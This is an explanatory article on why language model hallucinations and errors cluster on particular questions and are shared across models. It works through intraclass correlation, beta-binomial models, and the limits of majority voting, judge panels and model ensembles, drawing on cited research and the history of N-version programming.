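# Why language model hallucinations cluster on particular questions, and what shared failures mean for reliability

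## What it means for errors to cluster on questions

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give false answers as fluently and confidently as true ones. Researchers call these answers hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". A model gets some questions wrong nearly every time and others almost never, and different models often fail on the same ones. This clustering matters for reliability because the usual ways of checking a doubtful answer (asking again, asking someone else, taking a vote) help only to the extent that different attempts and sources err on different questions.

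For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The word has one, but the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten independent trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested in May 2025, performed similarly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. A user who assumed DeepSeek-V3's first wrong answer was bad luck and asked nine more times would still not have got the right one.

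A language model can give different answers to the same question because it produces text by sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so asking again returns much the same text. Less probable tokens come up more often at higher temperatures.

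The question-level error rate, θ, is the probability that a given model answers a given question wrongly on a fresh attempt. Nobody can observe θ directly, and ten trials give only a rough estimate. A question with an error rate of 74% would still produce ten wrong answers in a row about one time in twenty. Errors cluster when θ differs from question to question, and they cluster most when every rate is close to 0 or 1. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, which pushes the rates close to 0 or 1, so a clustering figure means little without the sampling temperature.

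Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to score models. A benchmark usually counts every wrong answer, including slips that nobody would call a hallucination, so "error" is the more accurate word in those cases.

### Two systems with the same error rate

Suppose two systems each get 10% of their answers wrong. System A has a 10% chance of error on every question. System B is always wrong on 100 of every 1,000 questions and always right on the other 900. A benchmark that asks each question once would give both a score of about 90%, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

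If we ask each of 1,000 questions three times and count the majority outcome as wrong when at least two of the three answers are wrong, the expected results are as follows.

| Wrong answers out of three | System A: number of questions | System B: number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 729 | 900 |
| 1 | 243 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 |

Each system gives 300 wrong answers out of 3,000. System A's wrong answers mostly occur one to a question, where the two right answers outvote them. Only 28 questions end with a wrong majority, so the error rate falls to 2.8%, and with five votes per question it would fall below 1%. System B's wrong answers occur three to a question, so its error rate after voting is still 10% and would remain so even with a thousand votes per question.

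Users can also detect some of System A's errors. On 270 of the 1,000 questions, its three answers include both right and wrong ones, and a user who saw the disagreement could look up the answer. System B's answers to any one question are all right or all wrong. If the wrong ones are also identical, a user can't tell from the answers which 100 questions it got wrong.

Real models fall between the two, and on some questions voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong 65% of the time, and further votes push that figure towards 100%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the general result that, as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

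### Repeated failure, shared failure and identical wrong answers

Discussions of clustering tend to confuse three things: one model failing repeatedly on a question, several models failing on the same question, and wrong answers being identical, whether they come from one model or several. Either of the first two can happen without the third.

A model can fail repeatedly on the same question while giving a different wrong answer each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The failures cluster on the question, but anyone who compared the answers could tell that at least two were wrong.

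When wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can win a vote even if the model gives it less than half the time. Bay and Yearick analysed a public log in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45% of them because the wrong answers were spread across many values.

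*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model repeats when asked the same question many times. The paper's test draws 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and adds the answer at temperature 0. The error is self-consistent if the temperature 0 answer is wrong and all 16 answers mean the same thing. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes a medical exam question about a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain whose doctors were testing for Lyme disease. Two versions of one model, Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, made the same error on it. When the answer options were shuffled, Llama3-8B moved from one answer to another, but Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark that asks the question once would give both models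 the same mark, but a clinician who asked twice would have some chance of catching Llama3-8B's error and very little chance of catching Llama3-8B-Instruct's.

Shared failure, or co-failure, means that several models get the same question wrong, whether or not their answers match. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and each gave a different wrong answer. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

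*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with more than 12,000 questions across many academic subjects. All 37 models failed on the same 160 questions. They all chose the same wrong option on only one question, and 36 of the 37 did so on six more. All but one of those seven questions had either the wrong answer in the benchmark's key or more than one correct option.

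Near-unanimity among so many models is a strict test, however, and pairs of models choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered its benchmark questions incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

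Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because the studies used different denominators and answer formats. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the models chose from a short list of options. Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors, so the second model may have answered correctly, and the models wrote their answers freely. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses an intermediate denominator. It compares five runs of one model with five runs of another on each question and, among the pairings in which at least one answer is wrong, measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. A low value can mean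 either that the models seldom fail together or that they give different wrong answers when they do, so the analysis treats the chance of a joint failure as a separate factor.

The distinction matters most for checking answers by agreement, which can expose only wrong answers that vary between samples. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a detector that measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies from sample to sample. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.88 for Llama3.1-8B on science questions when the errors varied between samples, and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. Ganesh and colleagues likewise concluded that a range of detection methods detect consistency, which is a poor proxy for correctness.

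Newer models show the limit too. Kalai and colleagues had four of them answer each of 4,326 short factual questions twice and withhold the answer if the model judged its two attempts inconsistent. By subtraction from their published scores, the share of questions with a wrong answer fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models also withheld some correct answers, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 71% right to 61%. The remaining errors probably include some that the models would repeat consistently and some that further questioning would have shown to be inconsistent, since two samples are a weak test and the models judged their own consistency.

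### Independent for one question, correlated over many

The same model answers can be independent in one sense and correlated in another, so claims about whether they are "independent" cause much confusion.

Fix one question and put it to a model several times, each time in a new session. Every answer comes from the same probabilities and no session has access to the others, so a wrong answer in the first session leaves the chances in the second exactly where they were. Given the question, the samples are independent. (Attempts within a single conversation are another matter, because the later answers follow on from the earlier text.)

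If we pick a question at random from a benchmark and see only whether the answers are right, a wrong first answer is a clue about what kind of question we picked. With System B, the chance that the second answer is wrong is 10% before we see the first and 100% after we learn that the first is wrong. With System A, it is 10% throughout. The first answer does not affect the second in either system. System B's answers are correlated because they share a question, and its chance of error differs from one question to another.

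Errors can cluster even when no question fails every time. Suppose System C is always right on 800 questions in 1,000 and has an even chance of error on each of the other 200. Its overall error rate is again 10%, but after one wrong answer, the chance of another on the same question is 50%. Majority voting does not lower the error rate, because on those 200 questions a majority of three answers is as likely to be wrong as a single answer. The intraclass correlation measures how strongly errors on the same question are linked, and it is 0 for System A and 1 for System B.

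Bay and Yearick compare the situation to a household survey. Five people from one household tell a pollster less about a country than five strangers would, because members of a household tend to be alike. They also used the mathematics log, which held five separate sessions, to check both senses of independence on real data. A problem's success rate barely changed from one session to the next (a correlation of about 0.0007), while two answers to the same problem, pooled over all 500 problems, had a correlation of about 0.40. These results come from one small model on one kind of task, but the usual way of sampling should produce the near-zero figure.

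### Who relies on independence

The most direct case is repeated sampling, in which developers draw many answers to one prompt and return either the most common one (self-consistency voting) or the one that a separate scoring model rates highest (best-of-n). Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, prove that the chance of every answer being wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of calls. The proof is sound for one fixed task with a fixed success rate above zero. For example, with an even chance of error, ten wrong answers in a row happen less than once in a thousand attempts. Putting a benchmark average into the same formula would be a mistake. For System B, with an average error of 10% and three calls per question, the formula gives one complete failure in 1,000 questions, but there are 100 because the same 100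 questions fail on every call.

Panels of model judges, which are language models that grade another model's answers, similarly rely on the judges making independent errors. Rautenberg and Schippkus show that if judges are independent and each is better than chance, their majority vote quickly becomes very reliable as judges are added. In their experiments, they simulated judges by flipping labels at random, which made the errors independent by design. Real judges make many of the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement by Kohli in which nine different judge models were worth about two independent votes.

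Shared errors can also limit an ensemble, a group of models whose answers a program combines. On the Colombian law benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes the shortfall to correlated errors. Weaker members can also pull a vote below the best model, so the six-point gap doesn't measure the effect of shared errors alone.

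A team can easily overlook this clustering when it calculates a benchmark's margin of error. If it asks 1,000 questions ten times each and treats all 10,000 marks as independent, the margin it reports will be too narrow. For the Llama-3 models and mathematics benchmarks that Bay and Yearick examined, 10,000 answers to one problem gave about as much information about overall accuracy as two independent answers would. After the first few samples per problem, writing new problems is more useful than collecting more answers.

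## Theory: repeated answers from one model

Bay and Yearick compared repeated answers to household surveys and used the formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for people interviewed in groups. They counted right answers, but counting wrong ones the same way gives the same correlation.

### From hidden error rates to a correlation

Suppose an evaluator picks a question at random from a benchmark and puts it to one model n times, each time in a new session. Each answer scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The scores are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the same scores is equally likely. For example, wrong, right, right is as likely as right, right, wrong. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that any infinite sequence of this kind behaves as if it came from two stages. The first stage draws a hidden error rate θ at random, and the second makes each answer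 wrong independently with probability θ. With a language model, the choice of question sets θ, and token sampling determines whether each answer is wrong.

Let p be the average of θ over all the questions, which is the benchmark's overall error rate. A single answer is wrong with probability p, so its score has variance p(1 − p). For a question with error rate θ, two answers are both wrong with probability θ². The average of θ² over the benchmark exceeds p² by exactly the variance of θ, so the covariance of the two scores is Var(θ). Dividing it by the variance of a single score gives the intraclass correlation:

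ρ = Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)]

A variance can't be negative, so ρ can't be either. It is 0 when every question has the same error rate and 1 when every rate is either 0 or 1. System C, which had a 50% chance of error on 200 of 1,000 questions and none on the rest, has a mean error rate of 0.1 and a variance of 0.04, so its ρ is 0.04/0.09, or about 0.44. ρ also shows how much one wrong answer raises the chance that the next answer to the same question is wrong, from p to p + ρ(1 − p). For System C, the chance rises from 10% to the 50% we found earlier.

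The number of wrong answers out of n, K, is the sum of the n scores. Its variance is the sum of their n variances and the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

Var(K) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A binomial distribution with a single error rate would have variance np(1 − p). The term in square brackets is the design effect, and the counts are overdispersed whenever it exceeds 1.

### What n answers are worth

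Suppose we use the fraction of wrong answers, K/n, to estimate the benchmark's error rate. With independent answers its variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Clustering multiplies that by the design effect, so n answers to one question are as informative as this many independent ones:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The effective sample size rises with n but never passes 1/ρ. If we split the variance of K/n into two parts, we can see why:

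Var(K/n) = Var(θ) + (average of θ(1 − θ)) / n

The first part comes from whether the chosen question happens to be easy or hard, and asking it again doesn't change that part. More answers do shrink the second part towards zero, because it is random variation between answers to the same question. Bay and Yearick show that the effective sample size reaches half its limit at n = (1 − ρ)/ρ. They also show that the formula still holds when some pairs of answers are more correlated than others, with the average correlation in place of ρ.

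This limit applies only to estimates of an average error rate. How often a vote is wrong and how often every answer is wrong both depend on the whole distribution of θ, but ρ summarises only its spread.

### The beta-binomial model

A common choice for that distribution is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its mean is a/(a + b). When a and b are small, most questions have error rates close to 0 or 1, and when they are large, the rates bunch around the mean. If θ follows a beta distribution, the number of wrong answers out of n follows a beta-binomial distribution:

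P(k wrong out of n) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k answers out of n, and B is the beta function, a standard integral that any statistics package can compute. The variance of a beta distribution is p(1 − p)/(a + b + 1), so the intraclass correlation is simply

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

For example, if error rates across questions follow a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution, the mean error rate is 10% and ρ is 0.5. About 62% of questions have an error rate below 1%, while 7.7% have a rate above 50%, including 1.4% with a rate above 90%. If the first k answers to a question are all wrong, the chance that the next one is wrong is (a + k)/(a + b + k), where a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. That chance is 10% for the first answer, 55% after one error, 70% after two and 91% after nine.

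Multiplying these chances gives the probability of a run of errors. Three answers are all wrong on 0.10 × 0.55 × 0.70 = 3.85% of questions. Exactly two are wrong on another 4.95%, so a majority of three is wrong on 8.8%. The comparison with independent errors at the same average rate looks like this:

| | Independent errors | Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 8.8% |
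| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 3.85% |
| All ten are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 1.3% |
| Effective sample size of ten answers | 10 | 1.8 |

Three-way voting removes about 72% of the errors in the first column and only 12% in the second. Repeating the same question indefinitely would raise the effective sample size from 1.8 to at most 2.

### Estimating ρ from counts of wrong answers

Researchers have to estimate ρ from the number of wrong answers to each question. The same problem arises in medicine. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (John, Bang and colleagues, 2026) studies the combined results of many patients who each try two treatments repeatedly. Each patient corresponds to a question here, and each treatment episode to an answer.

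One of the methods they set out is analysis of variance, which compares the variation between questions with the variation within them. With M questions, n answers to each and kⱼ wrong answers on question j, it needs two quantities:

MS(between) = [Σkⱼ²/n − (Σkⱼ)²/(Mn)] / (M − 1)

MS(within) = [Σkⱼ − Σkⱼ²/n] / (Mn − M)

The estimate of ρ is then

[MS(between) − MS(within)] / [MS(between) + (n − 1) × MS(within)]

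For 1,000 questions with three answers each, the counts expected under Beta(0.1, 0.9) give mean squares of 0.180 between questions and 0.045 within them. The resulting estimate is 0.50, the correct value for this distribution.

The method becomes unreliable on a saturated benchmark, where the model gets nearly every question right. Suppose only three of the 3,000 answers are wrong. If all three belong to one question, the variation within questions is zero and the estimate is exactly 1. If they belong to three different questions, the estimate falls slightly below zero, though the true value cannot be negative. Bay and Yearick warn that a benchmark with many questions the model always or never solves can produce small or negative estimates, and advise replacing negative estimates with zero. This keeps the estimate within the possible range, but the errors can still appear completely clustered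 or not clustered at all depending on how just three wrong answers are distributed.

Maximum likelihood, the other common method, finds the a and b that make the observed counts most probable under the beta-binomial model, then calculates ρ from them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to forecast how many problems a model will solve at least once in up to 1,000 attempts, given far fewer attempts per problem. On mathematics, programming and safety datasets with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, the forecasts were more accurate than those of two earlier methods. Maximum likelihood also works when the number of attempts varies between problems, which allowed the researchers to devote more of their attempts to the hardest ones.

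Kazdan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge as attempts accumulate, provided that every success rate lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that a and b stay within fixed bounds. Both conditions may not hold on a saturated benchmark. If the model always answers some questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, the likelihood keeps rising as a and b shrink towards zero, so the estimate of ρ approaches 1. If every answer is correct, any value of ρ fits equally well. They add that the forecast can be wrong even with unlimited attempts, because real error rates may not follow a beta distribution.

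Switching to another estimator does not easily solve the problem. John and colleagues count more than 25 estimators. One that they test, extended quasi-likelihood, fails whenever a patient's count is zero or the maximum, so they add 10⁻⁸ to such counts. Those counts are the most common ones when answers are strongly clustered. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, which covers ratings on a continuous scale, finds that analysis of variance tends to underestimate ρ, and that it gives nearly the same estimate as the review's maximum-likelihood alternative when ρ is high.

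The task is harder still without an answer key, because errors can't be observed directly. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, consider a language model that repeatedly judges whether an item is correct when the true label is unknown, so their beta-binomial model has to infer the labels as well as the judge's error rates. In simulations with ten judgments per item, where the false acceptance and false rejection rates added up to 0.25, maximum likelihood was almost unbiased at a ρ of 0.25. At a ρ of 0.90, it underestimated the sum of the two rates by 0.19 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 36% of the time. When a judge repeats itself on nearly every item, the extra judgments add almost no information about whether it is right.

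### The separate limit on voting

Voting has its own limit, which ρ does not determine. The vote on each question settles on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. The accuracy of voting over a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions on which the modal answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that produces the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. As more of the model's answers are put to a vote, the right answer's chance of winning falls towards zero, but slowly. It still wins a little under half the time with 100 votes and about 15% of the time with 10,000. The chance falls much faster when the wrong answer has a larger lead. If the model gave the wrong answer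 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the right answer would win a vote of 101 only about 2% of the time.

On a question like this, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong, but it also raises the chance that at least one sample is right. With a 45% success rate, ten samples include a right answer 99.7% of the time. A system that could recognise the right answer would therefore do much better than one that only counts votes.

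For questions with just two possible answers, the modal answer is wrong whenever θ exceeds one half. Under Beta(0.1, 0.9), that is true of 7.7% of questions. A single answer has a 10% error rate, and majority voting lowers it to 8.8% with three votes and 8.4% with five, but never below 7.7%. The limit is lower if wrong answers can scatter over many values, but a, b and ρ don't determine how much lower, because they don't describe whether wrong answers match.

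### The chance that at least one answer is right

If a system can check answers, as a programmer can by running code against tests, it needs only one of n answers to be right. For a question the model gets wrong with probability θ, the chance that all n answers are wrong is θⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Averaged over questions whose θ follows Beta(0.1, 0.9), that chance is about 0.105 × n^(−0.9), a power law. Ten answers are all wrong on 1.3% of questions, 100 on about 0.17% and 1,000 on about 0.02%. Each tenfold increase in the number of answers therefore divides the failures by about eight. If errors were independent at the 10% average rate, each extra answer would divide them by ten.

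Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how exponential decay on every question can produce a power law in the average. Easy questions contribute little to the average after a few attempts. The questions that still matter become fewer and harder, and solving them takes more and more attempts. The researchers prove that a power law appears if the density of questions with success rate s behaves like s^(b − 1) as s approaches zero, and that the converse holds under mild conditions. The exponent of the decay is b, the same b as in the error distribution when that distribution is Beta(a, b).

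They checked the explanation on existing logs of Pythia language models attempting 128 mathematics problems, and of jailbreaking attacks, which try to get a model to comply with a harmful request, on 159 prompts. On each problem or prompt, the failure measure fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The averages followed power laws, except for attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the average fell faster than any power law. Every prompt worked on that model within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the fall.

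Very hard questions also explain why two benchmarks with the same error rate and ρ can behave quite differently. The three distributions below all have a mean error rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.5. The last column assumes each question has only two possible answers.

| Error rates across questions | Majority of three wrong | All ten wrong | Majority wrong, unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.2% of questions at 55%, the rest at 0 | 10.45% | 0.05% | 18.2% |
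| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 8.80% | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| 5.3% of questions at 100%, the rest at 5% | 5.95% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

In the first case, voting increases errors, but ten attempts almost always include a right answer. In the third, voting removes nearly half the errors, but the model still gets a hard core of questions wrong however many answers we draw. Ten answers have an effective sample size of 1.8 in all three cases. A developer therefore can't tell from the error rate and ρ alone whether voting or retrying will help. The hard core can remain uncertain even with long logs, because we can't use 10,000 attempts to distinguish a question the model never gets right from one it gets right once in 100,000 attempts.

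### When repetition does drive errors down

None of this contradicts the proofs that repetition works. In the method that Rautenberg and Schippkus analyse, a model answers one fixed prompt many times, a judge accepts or rejects each answer, and further judges vote on the accepted ones. The system then picks at random from the answers that survive. If t is the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, and T and F the corresponding chances for a majority of the further judges, the probability that the chosen answer is wrong is

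θfF / [(1 − θ)tT + θfF]

When f is below one half and the votes are independent, F shrinks exponentially as judges are added, and the probability of choosing a hallucination shrinks with it. On one of the paper's test prompts, a small model, Qwen3-4B, failed to give the sixth word of a sentence 54% of the time. With a judge that is right 75% of the time, the formula gives a 28% chance that an accepted answer is wrong. Adding a vote of 17 equally good independent judges lowers this to about 0.5%.

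The formula does not include the number of times the model answers. More answers make the system less likely to have nothing to return, but only better judging makes the returned answer more trustworthy. The paper's "pipeline failure" rate covers only cases in which the judge accepts no answer, so it does not count returned hallucinations as failures.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result without a separate judge. Their method generates N answers and runs a knockout tournament in which the model compares two answers at a time, K times per pair. If the model gives a right answer with probability g > 0, and picks the right one from any mixed pair with probability c > 0.5, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most

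(1 − g)ᴺ + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(c − 0.5)²)

The first term covers the case where the model generated no right answer, and the second covers the case where a right answer lost a match. Both approach zero as N and K grow. A tournament can therefore select a right answer that would lose a vote, provided the model is better at comparing answers than at producing them. The paper also describes a league version, which ranks answers by average win rate and can still work when the model consistently prefers the wrong answer in some pairs.

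Chen and colleagues define g and c for a single problem and say that they don't describe a benchmark. This matters when errors cluster on particular questions, because the number of attempts needed depends on the chance of success on each question. That chance may be above zero for every question and still be too small to be useful. Getting at least one correct answer with 99.9% probability takes 10 attempts on a question with a 50% error rate, 688 if the error rate is 99%, and about 69,000 if it is 99.99%. At temperature 0, or with settings that discard unlikely tokens, the chance of success can be exactly zero, in which case more attempts don't help.

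With the 17 judges above, a question that the model gets wrong 99% of the time would still yield a hallucination about 29% of the time, because so few right answers reach the judges. The condition on the judge can fail in the same way, since a judge can have its own hard questions. If it accepts a particular false answer 60% of the time, a majority of 17 votes accepts it 80% of the time. Zhang and Martinez simulated judges with different degrees of clustering and found that single judgments were right about 86% of the time throughout. A majority of ten was right 99.6% of the time at a ρ of 0, 88.5% at 0.5 and 86.5% at 0.9, where voting no longer helped.

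Where the conditions do hold, the gains can be very large. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move ruins it. They gave each move to a fresh model call and kept sampling until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. They also discarded badly formed responses, which they regarded as a sign of correlated errors. Relatively small models completed the task without a mistake.

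In the least favourable case, where all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the chance that this procedure chooses wrongly on a step is

1 / [1 + ((1 − θ)/θ)ᵏ]

If every step has a 1% error rate and a move needs a four-vote lead to be chosen, the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 1%. This calculation assumes that the right move is the most likely one at every step. If a single step had an error rate of 60%, voting with the same four-vote lead would produce the wrong move there 84% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would make that error more likely.

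## Theory: several models failing on the same question

Engineers who build safety-critical software studied shared failure long before anyone compared chatbots. An exact copy of a faulty program is useless as a backup because it fails on the same inputs as the original. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Engineers hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why they generally don't. Their argument is the same as ours for repeated answers from a single model, with programs in place of answers.

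### Independent development without independent failure

Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programmers, each of whom could write a program to the same specification. For any input, θ is now the share of those programs that would fail on it. Developing versions independently amounts to drawing programs at random from the population. On a given input, two programs drawn this way both fail with probability θ². If E stands for the average over all the inputs that arise in use, and p for the average failure rate, then

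P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the probability that both fail would be p². The extra term, Var(θ), is zero only when every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Two similar coins illustrate this. Under one of two equally likely conditions, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under the other, 60% of the time. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent, even though neither coin affects the other.

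The excess is tiny for the coins but can be very large when failures are rare. In one of the report's hypothetical populations, 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail. A single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. The correlation between two programs' failures is only 0.03, but they fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote needs 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula.

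Eckhardt and Lee prove that if no input makes more than half the programs in the population fail, a majority vote is on average more reliable than a single program. If some inputs make more than half fail, adding programs to the vote makes it more likely to fail on those inputs. In one of their examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven programs and rises as more are added.

These results are averages over all the programs a project might have drawn, so two particular programs could still fail on entirely different inputs. The model is also hard to apply to real software, because measuring θ on each input would take more programs than any project can write. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it as essentially conceptual for that reason. The model's main prediction agrees with an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found strongly correlated failures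 among 27 separately written programs (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*).

### When different methods find different inputs hard

If all the programs come from one population, the excess can't be negative, because a variance can't be. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions developed by different methods. An input that is hard for programs written by method A may be easy for programs written by method B, so each method needs its own θ. The same reasoning then gives

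P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance can be negative. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input. Programs written by method A fail on 10% of the first kind and 30% of the second, and those written by method B do the reverse. Any single program fails on 20% of inputs. Two programs written by the same method fail together on 5% of inputs, while two written by different methods fail together on 3%, which is better than the 4% we would get if failures were independent.

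Littlewood and Miller found that using diverse methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. For two versions, this is because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than same-method pairs do on average, but it may fail together more often than two programs written by the better method.

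*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes two ways to seek this kind of diversity. A project can let each team work as it likes and hope that natural differences between people prevent identical mistakes, or it can force the teams to differ, for example by giving them different programming languages. Buying answers from several AI companies resembles the first approach, since the customer doesn't control how the models differ.

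The covariance formula applies unchanged to two language models, with θ_A and θ_B as their error rates on a question, because answers from separate sessions are independent once the question is fixed. If A and B are the same model, the covariance becomes Var(θ), as in repeated sampling.

### Two ways to measure error correlation

The error correlation, φ, is the ordinary correlation between two models' records when we score each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0:

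φ = [P(both wrong) − p_A p_B] / √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)]

Two models that are each wrong on 20% of questions, and both wrong on 8%, have a φ of (0.08 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.25. φ can be misleading when the models differ in accuracy. If model A is wrong on 5% of questions, and model B is wrong on all of those and another 15%, the overlap is as large as possible, but φ is only 0.46.

Tetrachoric correlation avoids this problem by assuming that each model has a hidden score on each question, that these scores follow a normal distribution, and that a model errs whenever its score falls below a threshold set by its error rate. The tetrachoric correlation, r, is the correlation between the two models' hidden scores that would produce the observed rate of joint failure. For the two models with 20% error rates, r is about 0.44. Both correlations describe the same pair of records, so anyone comparing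 correlations across studies needs to know which kind each study used.

### The ceiling on choosing among answers

Correlations between pairs of models can miss failures shared by a larger pool. The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) uses β to set a limit on three common designs: majority votes; routers, which send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly; and cascades, which try a cheap model first and switch to a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence seems low.

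All three return an answer that one of the models gave. On a question that every model gets wrong, whichever answer the system returns is therefore wrong. These questions make up a share β of the total, so the system's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. A perfect selector, which always finds a right answer if any model has given one, would reach that ceiling exactly. The most that any selection rule can add to the best single model is

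(1 − β) − (accuracy of the best model) = (error rate of the best model) − β

On the Colombian law benchmark, β was 1.6%, yet the majority vote scored about six points below the best model. A perfect selector would have beaten that model by 7.9 points. A low β leaves room for improvement, but a developer still has to find a way to achieve it.

The ceiling is an old result about combining classifiers, as Chen acknowledges, but Chen adds a way to use it before building anything. A developer grades all the models on a random sample of questions, counts the questions that every model got wrong, and calculates a lower confidence limit for β. For example, if all the models fail on 20 questions out of 400, we can be 95% confident that β is at least 3.3%, so no selection rule can exceed 96.7%. If the best model is known to score 94%, selection could gain at most 2.7 points, which may not cover the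 cost of running the other models.

This calculation depends on a correct answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly counts as a failure, and β comes out too high. The sample also has to resemble the questions users will ask.

The proof does not cover a system in which a further model reads the answers and writes its own, or one that looks up a source, because either may produce a right answer that none of the models gave. Asking the same models again can also raise the ceiling. With one answer from each of m models, β is the average of θ₁θ₂…θₘ over the questions. With ten answers from each, it is the average of the tenth power of that product, which is lower unless the product is 0 or 1 on every question.

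### What pairwise correlations leave open

Developers often judge whether a group of models is diverse by its average pairwise correlation. This can't determine β once there are three or more models. Let three models each be wrong on 20% of questions and each pair on 8%, so that φ is 0.25 for every pair. If t is the share of questions on which all three are wrong, the other shares follow:

- exactly two are wrong on 3(0.08 − t)
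- exactly one is wrong on 3(0.04 + t)
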